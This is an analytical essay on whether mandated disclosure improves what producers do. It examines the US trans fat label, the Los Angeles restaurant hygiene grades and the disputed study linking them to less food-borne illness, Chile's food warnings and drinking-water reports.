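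The FDA had estimated in 2003 that replacing trans fat worth 0.1 percent of a person's calories with monounsaturated fat, the type in olive oil, lowers their risk of coronary heart disease by 0.147 percent through LDL cholesterol alone. Replacing it with saturated fat has practically no effect through LDL. When the effect on HDL cholesterol is included, the estimated reductions are 0.287 percent for monounsaturated fat and 0.184 percent for saturated fat. A cookie made with palm oil, which is high in saturated fat, may therefore still be an improvement, but the benefit depends on the HDL effect, which the FDA considered less certain.

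### What happened in people's blood

Product studies rely mostly on labels and don't show what people ate, but blood samples avoid both problems. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention measured four trans fats in the blood of 229 white adults from a national health survey in 2000 and 292 from the same survey in 2009. Their combined level fell by 58 percent between the two surveys (CDC, 2012).

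In *Blood Levels of Trans Fats Among American Adults Fell*, Restrepo (2017) later estimated the decline for adults of all races. Blood levels of trans fats fell by 52.5 percent between the 1999–2000 and 2009–2010 surveys, after adjustment for changes in the population and its habits.

These results are the best evidence that the fall was real, because rounding the number on a packet can't lower customers' blood levels. They are much weaker evidence about the cause, because both studies compare two points in time with no unaffected group, and blood levels reflect restaurant meals as well as packaged food.

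Restrepo also found that the trans fat most common in partially hydrogenated oil fell by 58.6 percent, while the one most common in dairy products fell by 51.3 percent. The dairy figure is a rough placebo test, since new recipes for crackers should have little effect on a fat that comes from milk. The test is imperfect because hydrogenated oil also contains some of the dairy type. Even so, the similar declines leave room for explanations other than new recipes, such as a broader change in diet.

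### Publicity, lawsuits and local bans

Food makers faced several other pressures around the time the label was introduced. In 2005 the government's dietary guidelines began advising people to eat as little trans fat as possible. In 2006 CSPI sued the fried chicken chain KFC over its frying oil. New York City's health board voted that December to restrict trans fat in restaurants, and Philadelphia and California later passed their own bans. Two years after New York acted, 13 jurisdictions had similar laws, according to *Cholesterol control beyond the clinic*.

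News coverage followed the bans and lawsuits more closely than the label. Rahkovsky and colleagues counted 15 reports on trans fat on American television evening news in 2006, the peak year. Five of these discussed the KFC lawsuit and only two discussed the new labels. New York's planned ban was also among the most frequent subjects. Coverage in 109 newspapers peaked in January 2007, just after the New York vote. Van Camp and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate search of newspapers and wire services.

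The timing of the changes in packaged food helps separate these influences. The large fall in hydrogenated oil in cookies came between 2001–02 and 2005–06, before the KFC lawsuit and the New York vote. The FDA had made its plan public in 1999 and final in 2003, so companies already knew about it. The early changes are what one would expect if makers were preparing for the label, but also if they were responding directly to the medical research, which had been accumulating since 1990 and was the reason for the rule.

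Canada introduced a trans fat label at almost the same time as the United States, so comparing the two countries can't show what would have happened without one. Canada also set voluntary limits for 2009 and threatened to legislate if companies missed them. Yet Hooker and Downs found trans fat on the labels of 30 percent of new Canadian cookies from 2006 to 2012, compared with 12 percent of American ones. Canada's stricter definition of "trans fat free" may explain part of that gap. The share of cookies with trans fat fell in both countries in 2009, so Hooker and Downs could not attribute the Canadian decline to the threat.

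### Restaurants changed without a label

Restaurants are the closest thing to a comparison group, because the rule did not cover them. Urban, Roberts and colleagues (2014), in *Sodium, Saturated Fat, and Trans Fat Content Per 1,000 Kilocalories*, used archived web pages to track the menus of three large American fast-food chains. The table shows the trans fat in the chains' large French fries, in grams per 1,000 calories.

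| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 11.5 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Chain C | 12.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

By 2009, trans fat in the fries at all three chains had fallen to zero. It changed little in their cheeseburgers, where it probably comes from the beef and cheese, so the fall in the fries reflects a change of frying oil.

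Comparing the unlabelled fries with the labelled supermarket foods is a poor test of the label, because restaurants faced separate pressures. The fries improved more over the same years, so a simple difference-in-differences calculation would make the label look useless or even harmful. But the local bans applied to restaurants, and KFC was a restaurant chain. Unnevehr and Jagmanaite (2008), in *Getting rid of trans fats in the US diet*, also conclude that the New York ban and the lawsuits mattered especially in food service. A national chain that has to buy a new oil for its New York branches has good reason to use it everywhere, and dozens of national chains had removed artificial trans fat within two years of the city's decision.

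The label may have indirectly helped restaurants replace trans fat. The FDA suggested in 2003 that if suppliers developed better oils for packaged food, restaurants might buy them too, even those with no interest in advertising the change. Two of the three chains in the table switched after 2007, when suppliers had already spent years developing such oils.

The restaurants show that companies could remove trans fat without a duty to disclose it. The label therefore can't explain all of the 58 percent fall in blood levels, because part of the fall came from unlabelled food. For packaged food, the label is still the most likely main cause, though no study here measures how much it contributed. It applied to every brand, companies had asked for a format that would reward new recipes, and many companies changed their recipes before the lawsuits and bans began.

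### Why the FDA still removed the oils

In November 2013 the FDA announced a preliminary finding that partially hydrogenated oils were not "generally recognized as safe", the legal status that lets companies use an ingredient without the agency's approval. The FDA finalized the finding in June 2015 and gave companies until 18 June 2018 to stop using the oils, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *Three Years After FDA Released Its Determination*.

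In 2011, after five years of labelling, 124 of the 270 supermarket foods that Otite and colleagues followed still had at least half a gram of trans fat per serving. Another 73 were labelled as having zero trans fat but listed partially hydrogenated oil as an ingredient. Progress had almost stopped, and companies that had not yet changed their products had little new reason to.

That remainder mattered because the US Institute of Medicine had advised that any increase in trans fat raises the risk of heart disease. A label could protect people who ate the unchanged popcorn and pies only if they read it and acted on it. A main advantage of removing trans fat is that it helps everyone without requiring anyone to shop differently, according to *The Demise of Artificial Trans Fat* (Wootan, Amico and colleagues, 2021), a history written partly by people who had campaigned for the change.

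According to *A Practical Perspective on Confronting the Obesity Epidemic*, the World Health Organization now also advises governments to limit artificial trans fat directly, either by capping it at 2 g per 100 g of total fat or by banning partially hydrogenated oils.

The label may also have made the later ban easier to adopt. Wootan and colleagues argue that voluntary changes by companies and state and local laws helped campaigners show that a national policy was feasible. Several commenters on the FDA's 1999 proposal had warned that substitutes for use in baking were expensive or scarce. But by 2013, when the agency moved to remove the oils, many companies were already selling products made without them.

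## Did restaurant hygiene grades make kitchens cleaner and diners safer?

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast three hidden-camera reports on dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors already visited each restaurant about twice a year and scored it out of 100, so researchers can compare scores from before and after the law.

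Jin and Leslie (2003) made that comparison in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* and reported that inspection scores rose, diners began to favour restaurants with good grades, and about 20 percent fewer people went into hospital with food-borne illness. Diners reacted to the grades, whereas shoppers hardly reacted to trans fat disclosure, so restaurant grading is a less clear example of disclosure working mainly by changing what firms do. The fall in illness made the case famous, but of the three findings it has held up least well.

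### How the cards worked

Before 1998, restaurants faced little penalty for a bad inspection. As Jin and Leslie (2005) explain in *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards*, the county did not fine restaurants for violations. It closed a restaurant only for a severe problem, such as an infestation, or after two consecutive scores below 60, and let it reopen once the owner had fixed the problems. Inspectors deducted five points for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet, so a restaurant could have all three faults at every inspection and stay open.

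Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. For scores below 70, the card showed the number instead of a letter. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to require restaurants to display their cards. Where a city had not required display, inspectors still issued a card, but the owner didn't have to show it. By the last quarter of 1998, about 80 percent of the restaurants that Jin and Leslie studied were in places that required display.

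### Higher inspection scores

The average score rose from about 75 in 1996 to 90 at the end of 1998, but most of that rise came from changes in how the county scored restaurants. In July 1997 inspectors stopped giving a mark for their overall impression, which could take up to 40 points off a restaurant's score. Jin and Leslie estimate that this change added 8.1 points to the average, and that a smaller revision in March 1998 added 2.3. They estimate that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, and voluntary cards by 3.3 points. The March revision lengthened the list of possible violations, which should have lowered scores if anything, so the cards may have caused some of the 2.3-point rise attributed to it.

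The 4.4 points are a before-and-after estimate. Every restaurant received a card at its first inspection after 16 January, so the county had no permanently ungraded restaurants for comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Jin and Leslie wrote that inspections and the rules for closing restaurants had stayed the same. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader dispute this in a 2018 appendix to an article critical of their work, citing local newspaper reports that the county began closing restaurants at three times the usual rate and hired dozens more inspectors. Some owners may have cleaned up because they feared closure more than a B. The ordinance that created the grades also required managers to obtain a food-safety certificate.

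Scores can also rise because inspectors become more generous, as some apparently did with restaurants just short of an A. To check whether kitchens really improved, Jin and Leslie looked at faults in the building itself, such as poor ventilation, which an inspector can't easily overlook because the next inspector would find them too. These faults fell by 19 percent. That is decent evidence that kitchens improved, though it doesn't separate the effect of the grades from that of the crackdown.

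The improvement seems to have continued. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the programme's start to 83 percent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Restaurants in poorer districts also caught up. In districts with incomes below the county median, the average score rose from 74.5 before the cards to 89.8 in the first year after them, while in richer districts it rose from 78.8 to 89.5. Much of both increases came from the scoring changes, and dropping the impression mark may also have narrowed the gap.

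### How diners reacted

Jin and Leslie calculated each restaurant's quarterly revenue from confidential sales-tax records. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's sales did not change when its score changed. Once display became compulsory, sales rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year in sales.

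This is the best supported of the three findings. Inspectors arrived at random times, so for much of 1998 some restaurants had cards while others were still waiting for their first graded inspection. The television reports and the crackdown affected both groups, but only one had grades. In cities where display was voluntary, restaurants with an A gained 3.3 percent, and those with lower grades did not do measurably worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners took a missing card to mean that the inspector had not visited yet.

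Diners knew something about restaurants' hygiene before 1998. Chain restaurants, which have a reputation to protect, were cleaner on average than independent ones, and company-run branches were cleaner than franchised ones. Restaurants in tourist areas, where few customers come back, were dirtier. Jin and Leslie published the full analysis in 2009 as *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*.

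The sales figures show that owners had a financial reason to improve, but much of the improvement came before diners could have responded to the grades. The cards' effect on scores had reached its full size by the second quarter of 1998, when most restaurants inspected were receiving their first card. Unless inspectors had become more lenient, owners seem to have prepared for the grade rather than waiting for sales to fall. As with trans fat, the expectation that consumers would respond may have mattered more than their actual response, though in Los Angeles consumers did respond as expected.

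### How a coefficient of −0.22 became 20 percent

For the illness estimate, Jin and Leslie used California hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. They counted an admission as food-borne if the diagnosed illness comes from food in more than 90 percent of cases. Their comparison groups were the rest of California and people admitted with other digestive disorders, which cleaner restaurants should not affect.

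Triple differences uses two comparison groups and subtracts one difference-in-differences from another. The first measures how much further hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell in Los Angeles than elsewhere. The second measures the same for other digestive disorders, to account for anything that changed hospital admissions in Los Angeles generally. The averages below come from Jin and Leslie's yearly counts.

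| Admissions per year | 1995–97 | 1998–99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne, Los Angeles | 412 | 330 | −20.0% |
| Food-borne, rest of California | 639 | 628 | −1.7% |
| Other digestive, Los Angeles | 56,896 | 61,110 | +7.4% |
| Other digestive, rest of California | 133,406 | 146,800 | +10.0% |

Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 18.3 percentage points more in Los Angeles than elsewhere. Admissions for other digestive conditions rose by 2.6 points less there, so a small part of the gap was probably unrelated to food. Subtracting those 2.6 points leaves a relative fall of 15.7 points.

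The published figure comes from a regression on the natural logarithm of monthly admissions in 57 postal districts. Its coefficient for food-borne illness under compulsory grading is −0.2243. A change in a logarithm multiplies the original quantity, so the coefficient has to go through the exponential function:

e^(−0.2243) ≈ 0.80

Admissions were therefore about 20 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Jin and Leslie got the same figure by adding 0.0271, the coefficient for other digestive disorders in Los Angeles, and reading the result, −0.197, directly as a 20 percent fall. The two methods match here only by chance. For voluntary cards, the exponential gives a fall of 19 percent, while Jin and Leslie's sum gives 13 percent.

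Twenty percent of about 400 admissions is only 80 people a year across the county. With numbers this small, one outbreak can hide any effect of cleaner kitchens.

### The salmonella outbreak

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader describe such an outbreak in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They were designing a trial of restaurant grades for King County, which includes Seattle, and had not set out to challenge the Los Angeles result. They assumed a 20 percent effect, but found that hospital admissions fluctuated too much for the trial to detect even that. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009, apart from one missing year. They also collected records of laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous than admissions. Los Angeles had about 1,700 confirmed salmonella cases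 a year in the late 1990s but only 213 admissions.

In the early 1990s, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, while Northern California had no overall increase. The cause was contaminated eggs, apparently mostly from one large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and cases then fell across the region. Salmonella accounted for 61 percent of the hospital admissions for food-borne illness that Jin and Leslie counted, and their data began in 1995, just after the outbreak's peak.

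Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak and did not grade restaurants. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the year Los Angeles introduced its cards, the rate fell by 20 percent there and by 41 percent in Orange County.

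As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues then reran Jin and Leslie's model as if the rest of Southern California had also introduced grades in 1998. None of those counties had changed its policy. San Diego and Riverside had graded restaurants for decades, and the others did not grade at all. For Los Angeles, the model gave a coefficient of −0.31, or a fall of 27 percent, slightly more than the published estimate because the data differed slightly. For the other counties, it gave −0.28, or a fall of 24 percent. The model therefore can't show that the cards caused the fall in Los Angeles.

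### The missing term

Ho and colleagues also found a fault in the model. A full triple-differences model lets each of the four groups in the admissions table change at its own rate. Jin and Leslie let food-borne and other digestive admissions change at different rates in Los Angeles, but assumed that both changed by the same percentage in the rest of California, where food-borne admissions fell slightly and the others rose by a tenth.

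An example in the appendix shows how this can produce a false result. Suppose the cards have no effect, and everywhere food-borne admissions fall by 10 percent while other digestive admissions rise by 10 percent. The faulty model averages the two trends outside Los Angeles and gets zero. Measured against that zero, food-borne admissions in Los Angeles fall by 10 percent and other digestive admissions rise by 10 percent. The model subtracts the second change from the first, so its estimate is that grading cut food-borne illness by 20 percent.

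The average for the rest of California appears in both halves of that subtraction, so it cancels out. In effect, the model only compared food-borne admissions with other digestive admissions inside Los Angeles. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) confirmed this in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, where they ran the original model on Los Angeles alone and got the same coefficients as with all of California.

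The next table converts Ho and colleagues' estimates for compulsory cards in 1995–1999 into percentages.

| Model | Compared with | Change in food-borne admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Rest of California | −27% |
| Missing term added | Rest of California | −18% |
| Missing term and campylobacter added | Rest of California | −10% |
| Missing term added | Rest of Southern California | 0% |

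Correcting the model alone still leaves a statistically significant fall of 18 percent, close to the original claim. The effect becomes indistinguishable from zero only when the comparison also accounts for the outbreak, as the last two estimates in the table do. One compares Los Angeles with other counties that had the outbreak. The other includes campylobacter, a common food-borne bacterium that Jin and Leslie left out, so that salmonella makes up less of the total.

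### Could the grades have helped the neighbours too?

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same issue of the journal. They maintain that food-borne admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They find a pronounced decline compared with central and Northern California, but no significant one compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. A restaurant chain might, for instance, have raised standards at all its branches in the region. If the grades did have this wider effect, comparing Los Angeles with its neighbours would hide a real benefit.

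According to Handan-Nader and Ho, Jin and Leslie now accept that the results are more trustworthy with the missing term included, and that admissions followed similar paths in Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California. The two sides still disagree about whether eggs or grades explain the similarity.

The timing fits the egg explanation better than the grading one. Salmonella rates in the region had been falling since the middle of the decade, well before the vote on grading. The supposed benefit also appears at full size across Southern California in the original model's results for the first quarter of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's own count, Los Angeles restaurants spent about 85 percent of that quarter without a grade card because inspectors had not yet visited. Grades that few people had seen are unlikely to have made kitchens cleaner in San Diego, 120 miles away.

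Handan-Nader and Ho also added data from 1993 and 1994, which include the peak of the outbreak. With those years included, food-borne admissions in Los Angeles were already on a different trend from those in Northern California before grading began, which undermines the comparison the reply depends on. Spillovers would also weaken the 2003 study, because it treated neighbouring areas as unaffected.

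Ho and colleagues tested whether the television reports that led to the law were one route for spillovers. Within Southern California, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell no more in districts that could receive the station's signal than in districts that could not. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference, and the test wouldn't detect spillovers through restaurant chains.

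Ho and colleagues have the much stronger argument. The outbreak explains why the fall began when it did, why it covered the whole region and why it was concentrated in salmonella, whereas spillovers explain only why it covered the whole region. The 20 percent figure should no longer count as evidence that grading prevents illness.

Their results don't rule out an effect on health, though. The zero in the table has a margin of error from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 22 percent. Their simulations suggest that a corrected model with a regional comparison group would detect a true 20 percent fall less than half the time. These data are probably too imprecise to show a 10 percent fall in admissions.

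### What remains of the case for cleaner kitchens

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or sales figures, and they offer no evidence against either. But the doubt about the illness results also applies to another part of the 2003 study, in which Jin and Leslie tried to separate the effect of diners switching restaurants from the effect of restaurants improving their hygiene.

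They sorted the restaurants in each district into three tiers by relative score and used sales to track where people ate. They estimated that admissions for food-borne illness fell by more than diners' movement between tiers could explain, and concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

The same estimates imply that meals at home became safer by about as much as restaurant meals. Jin and Leslie attributed this to supermarkets, which also received grades. Safer eggs would have produced the same pattern, since people eat eggs both at home and in restaurants. The test used only Los Angeles data from 1996 to 1998, so it could not distinguish between the two explanations by comparing Los Angeles with other places.

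The evidence that restaurants changed their practices therefore rests on the inspection scores, especially the decline in building faults. It supports a modest improvement in kitchens, due partly to the grades and partly to the crackdown and the new certificates. Nobody has shown that diners' health improved, or reliably measured how much of any gain came from cleaner kitchens and how much from diners choosing better restaurants.

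### How the 20 percent figure spread

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the 2003 study, and in 2005 Jin and Leslie recommended that every American city make restaurants post grades. New York City followed in July 2010 and set aside $3.2 million for grading, increasing its food safety budget by about 19 percent. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, quotes Mayor Michael Bloomberg calling the grades "wildly popular".

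To see how much the study influenced these decisions, Ho and colleagues searched newspapers for places that had considered disclosing restaurant hygiene since 2003. They found 44 in seven countries. In 27 of these places, or 61 percent, officials or commentators cited the illness finding, nearly always as settled fact. One exception was the health officer of Hamilton, Ontario, who doubted that anyone could isolate the effect of the grades. The citations show that the finding was a standard argument for grading, but they don't prove that it changed anyone's vote, and the search was not exhaustive.

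Most of these places used the study to argue for compulsory display, which it did not particularly support. Jin and Leslie found similar effects on illness whether display was compulsory or voluntary, but they warned against reading much into the similarity, because owners in cities where display was voluntary may have expected it to become compulsory.

Scholars also relied on the study. According to Ho and colleagues, *Full Disclosure* based its treatment of restaurant grades entirely on the Los Angeles evidence. The book's theory has therefore lost the health evidence for one of the two cases that fit it best. In August 2019, a few months before the re-analysis appeared in print, the National League of Cities' *Making Health Policy Consumer Friendly with Restaurant Grading* still promoted grades on the grounds that growing evidence showed they improved hygiene.

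### Evidence from other places

Two counties next to Los Angeles later copied its system almost exactly, San Bernardino in 2004 and Kern in 2006. Ho and colleagues compared each with a weighted mix of other counties that had similar illness rates beforehand, and found no sign of a benefit in either. Reported illness in Kern rose after grading began, but it also rose in the comparison counties, probably because laboratories had adopted new tests that detect more cases.

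The trial in King County is stronger evidence because it used a stepped-wedge design, in which areas adopt a policy in random order until all of them have it. Handan-Nader and Ho report that the trial found no evidence of any health benefit and had an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in reported illness, though it could have missed a smaller fall. The researchers designed the grading system themselves, so the result may not apply to letter grades like those in Los Angeles. The evidence from these three counties also doesn't show what happened everywhere else that adopted grades, including New York.

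Grades could raise inspection scores and still prevent little illness if the scores are a poor measure of risk. The FDA's model food code recommended grading for several decades, but the agency dropped the recommendation in 1976 because it doubted that grades were useful. Conditions in a kitchen change from day to day, and some inspectors mark more strictly than others. Ho and colleagues report that studies of whether low-scoring restaurants cause more outbreaks have had mixed results. The Los Angeles outbreak began on an egg ranch, which restaurant inspectors did not visit.

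## How typical are these three cases?

The toxics inventory, the trans fat label and the Los Angeles grade cards became famous because people believed they had worked. Cases chosen that way will make disclosure look better than it usually is, even if every study of them is careful. Suppose twenty disclosure laws each reduce some hazard by 5 percent, and the typical study is off by about 10 points in either direction. A few studies will report a fall of 15 percent or more, and those are the laws that other cities will copy. Timing had a similar effect in Los Angeles, where a salmonella outbreak was fading just as the cards went up, which made the cards look more effective.

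A wider set of cases gives more mixed results. In 2004, Fung and colleagues graded eight American disclosure systems and judged three highly effective, three moderately effective (including the toxics inventory) and two ineffective. Even these results don't give a success rate for disclosure laws in general, because the study selected mature systems with strong public backing and extensive research, and weak laws are less likely to have any of these.

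### Chile's warning labels

Since 2016 Chile has required food makers to print a warning on the front of any packet whose contents exceed a set concentration of calories, sugar or certain other nutrients. The limits differ between solids and liquids but are otherwise the same for every kind of food.

*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that shoppers moved from products with a warning to products without one, mostly where they had wrongly believed the product with the warning was healthy. For example, most people would learn nothing new from a warning on a chocolate bar, but they might from one on a breakfast cereal. The paper also found that makers changed their recipes substantially, and that the new recipes bunched at the legal limits.

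The bunching just below the limit is unusually good evidence that the law itself changed recipes. A fashion for healthy eating would give makers a reason to use less sugar, but no reason to stop there. The bunching also points to a weakness in the law's design. If the limit were 10 g per 100 g, a maker at 11 g could escape the warning by removing just over 1 g. But a maker at 40 g would still have to carry the warning after removing 5 g, even though that would take far more sugar out of people's diets.

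The three economists valued the labels using a model of what shoppers buy and how firms set prices and recipes. They estimate that the labels made consumers better off by the equivalent of 1.8 percent of their spending, and that firms' responses increased this gain. Shoppers and firms therefore both contributed, whereas with trans fat there is little sign that shoppers did much. The 1.8 percent measures the benefit to shoppers, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in sugar came from shoppers switching products and how much came from new recipes.

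Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle found in *Food Labeling Policies* that, across a wide range of foods, people's sugar intake fell by 9 percent and their calorie intake by 6 percent. Shoppers switched between products of the same kind, such as cereals, and seldom between kinds of food. The bunching varied a great deal between categories, as one would expect if some recipes are much more expensive to change than others.

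Far more research covers how shoppers respond to labels than how producers do. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, a pooled analysis by Song and colleagues, drew on 156 studies of how people respond, 101 of them randomised trials. In that analysis, nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.61, so someone who would have picked it half the time would now pick it 78 percent of the time. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a review of how producers respond, found only 39 suitable studies, 21 of them from Australia and New Zealand.

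The trials may also overstate how much warnings change what people buy in shops. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies*, a modelling study for England, used the pooled results to assume that warnings would cut the energy people buy in packaged food by 12.9 percent through changes in shopping alone. In Chile, calorie intake fell by about half as much, even though reformulated products were also on sale. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but people probably look at labels more closely in a trial than on an ordinary shopping trip.

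### Drinking water, where customers can't switch

American drinking-water reports are a valuable test of whether disclosure can work when customers can't switch suppliers, because a household usually has no other source of tap water. A 1996 law requires each community water supplier to prepare an annual report for its customers that lists any violations of the federal standards and explains what they could mean for health. The first reports came out in July 1999 and covered 1998.

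Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimate that having to mail the report to every customer led larger suppliers to cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent. The Transparency Policy Project puts the reduction in severe health violations at 40 to 57 percent.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis for 46,900 suppliers nationwide, using data from 1990 to 2001. The law treats suppliers differently by size, so they compared suppliers in different size groups.

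| People served | What the supplier must do with its report | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Provide it on request | 25,847 |
| 501 to 9,999 | Publish it locally, for instance in a newspaper | 16,906 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Mail it to customers | 3,732 |
| 100,000 or more | Mail it and post it online | 415 |

The study paired each supplier above a size threshold with a similar one below it, matching on region, ownership, water source and past violations. It then used difference-in-differences to compare the pairs before and after 1998. Suppliers that had to publish their reports committed about 0.039 fewer health violations a year than they otherwise would have, a 33 percent fall from the average of 0.119. The effect appeared immediately and lasted through 2001. Placebo tests for each year from 1994 to 1997 found no effect.

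The timing resembles that of the trans fat label and the grade cards. Violations fell during 1998, at least six months before any customer could have read about them. Suppliers seem to have acted because they knew a report was coming.

The size of the fall is less certain. In the matched pairs, before any statistical adjustment, violations fell by 0.023 among suppliers that had to publish and rose by about 0.016 among the smallest suppliers, which served as the comparison group. That rise accounts for around two fifths of the estimated effect and may have had unrelated causes. When Baker and colleagues left out the 4,147 suppliers with 10,000 or more customers, they no longer detected an effect in their preferred model. The improvement may therefore have come mainly from large suppliers, which also had to mail their reports. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that disclosure mattered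 but the method did not. The paper's direct tests of mailing and online posting gave conflicting results.

Suppliers might also have reduced one hazard by increasing another. Disinfectant kills microbes but leaves by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues found no increase in by-product violations, but these were so rare that a modest increase could have gone undetected.

Suppliers were almost certainly not responding to lost sales. Nearly all of them are local monopolies, and half are publicly owned. Baker and colleagues calculate that drinking accounts for perhaps 3 percent of the water a household uses, so a supplier's sales would hardly fall even if every customer switched to bottled water. They also doubt that voters forced the change, because suppliers responded about equally in rich and poor counties and in Democratic and Republican ones. They instead favour the explanation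 that operators learned to run their plants better once they had to report violations to customers.

This argument works by elimination, and parts of it are weak. County averages are a crude guide to the people a small water supplier serves, so the lack of a pattern provides little evidence about political pressure. The learning explanation also has a problem. The smallest suppliers had to compile a report too, but only the others had to put it in front of the public. If compiling the report had been enough to teach operators something, the smallest suppliers should have improved as well.

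### Calories on menus and fat on packets

Calorie counts on menus have changed what some customers order. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015) cites a study that found calories per transaction at Starbucks fell 6 percent after the chain had to post calorie counts. Customers did not get measurably better at stating how many calories a product contained, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when explaining their choices. They also bought fewer calories at branches that did not post the counts. This evidence is about customers and does not show whether menu labelling makes chains change their recipes.

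The general nutrition panel on American packaged food, compulsory since 1994, is a better comparison for trans fat. Sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after the panel appeared, and Fung and colleagues note that the drop was larger in supermarkets in high-income areas. But most food companies left their main products unchanged and launched low-fat or low-salt versions beside them. Americans ate less fat in the early 1990s, but fat consumption per person rose markedly between 1997 and 2000.

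Twelve years later, regulators added a trans fat line to the same panel. Shoppers were just as hurried, but recipes changed much more, so the panel's readability can't explain the difference. Trans fat was a single ingredient that makers could often replace without customers noticing, whereas taking the fat out of a salad dressing changes its taste. Makers that removed trans fat could also advertise zero trans fat.

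### Disclosures that changed little

A 1988 American law requires large employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. Fung and colleagues found few documented cases in which an employer changed its mind after giving notice. Preventing closures was not the law's main purpose, but the law also did little for workers. Many employers had already given notice voluntarily, and notice does not create other jobs in a town that is losing its main employer. Some workers who received new information found jobs sooner, but those who did not find one right away tended to stay unemployed longer than workers who had received no notice.

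Few patients knew about the report cards on hospitals and doctors that several US states published during the 1990s, even though hospital safety seemed a much more promising subject for disclosure. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Most patients went on relying on their doctor, friends and family. Patients often can't choose a hospital anyway, because they arrive in an emergency or their insurer limits the options.

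The figures were also poor. Telling an error from an unavoidable complication can take a long investigation, and often only a few people saw what happened. A hospital that began to record its mistakes honestly could therefore look worse than one that did not, which gives managers a reason to resist reporting. Fung and colleagues judged these systems ineffective, although heart-surgery report cards had some effects, not all of them good.

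Consumer credit has the longest record. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to disclose the annual percentage rate (APR), which combines interest and some fees into one number. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) cites research in which 90 percent of consumers misunderstood how the APR relates to the interest rate a lender quotes. It also cites a study more relevant to producers, which found no measurable improvement in interest rates after a 1988 law on credit card disclosures. Borrowers can usually choose among several lenders, so the freedom to switch was evidently not enough to make disclosure improve rates.

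### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, use examples like these to argue that mandated disclosure fails in general. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure requirements, including some for pawnshops, surgeons and dog breeders. They then reviewed the research on whether these requirements inform people and improve their decisions.

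Much of that research has dismal results. One website hid an offer of $1,000 in its software licence, and nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later. Roughly one in a thousand online shoppers opened the terms of sale, and those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged more than 2,000 words. In a study of conversations between doctors and patients, only 9 percent of decisions met the researchers' standard for a fully informed choice.

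Ben-Shahar and Schneider regard these failures as inherent in mandatory disclosure. A disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, firms assemble and present them properly, and readers notice, understand and use them. A form that covers everything relevant to a mortgage is too long to read. Shorter forms don't solve the problem, because people receive so many that reading them all would leave no time for anything else. Simplifying a form also leaves out facts that matter to somebody, and lawmakers tend to put them back after a scandal.

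They add that disclosure costs more than it appears to. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent $114,528 setting up a programme to tell patients about living wills and similar documents. Such costs are hardest on small organisations, while the benefits go mainly to educated people, who need the least help. Legislators may also feel they have dealt with a problem once they have required somebody to disclose it. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of the pair's later book, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed".

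### Does the argument reach producers?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who don't read or don't understand disclosures. That is damaging to a law meant to help borrowers choose a loan, but much less so to the drinking-water law, under which violations fell before there was anything to read. Similarly, workers understood only about 60 percent of the chemical safety sheets their employers had to provide, according to Fung and colleagues, yet 30 percent of employers in one survey said they had switched to safer chemicals.

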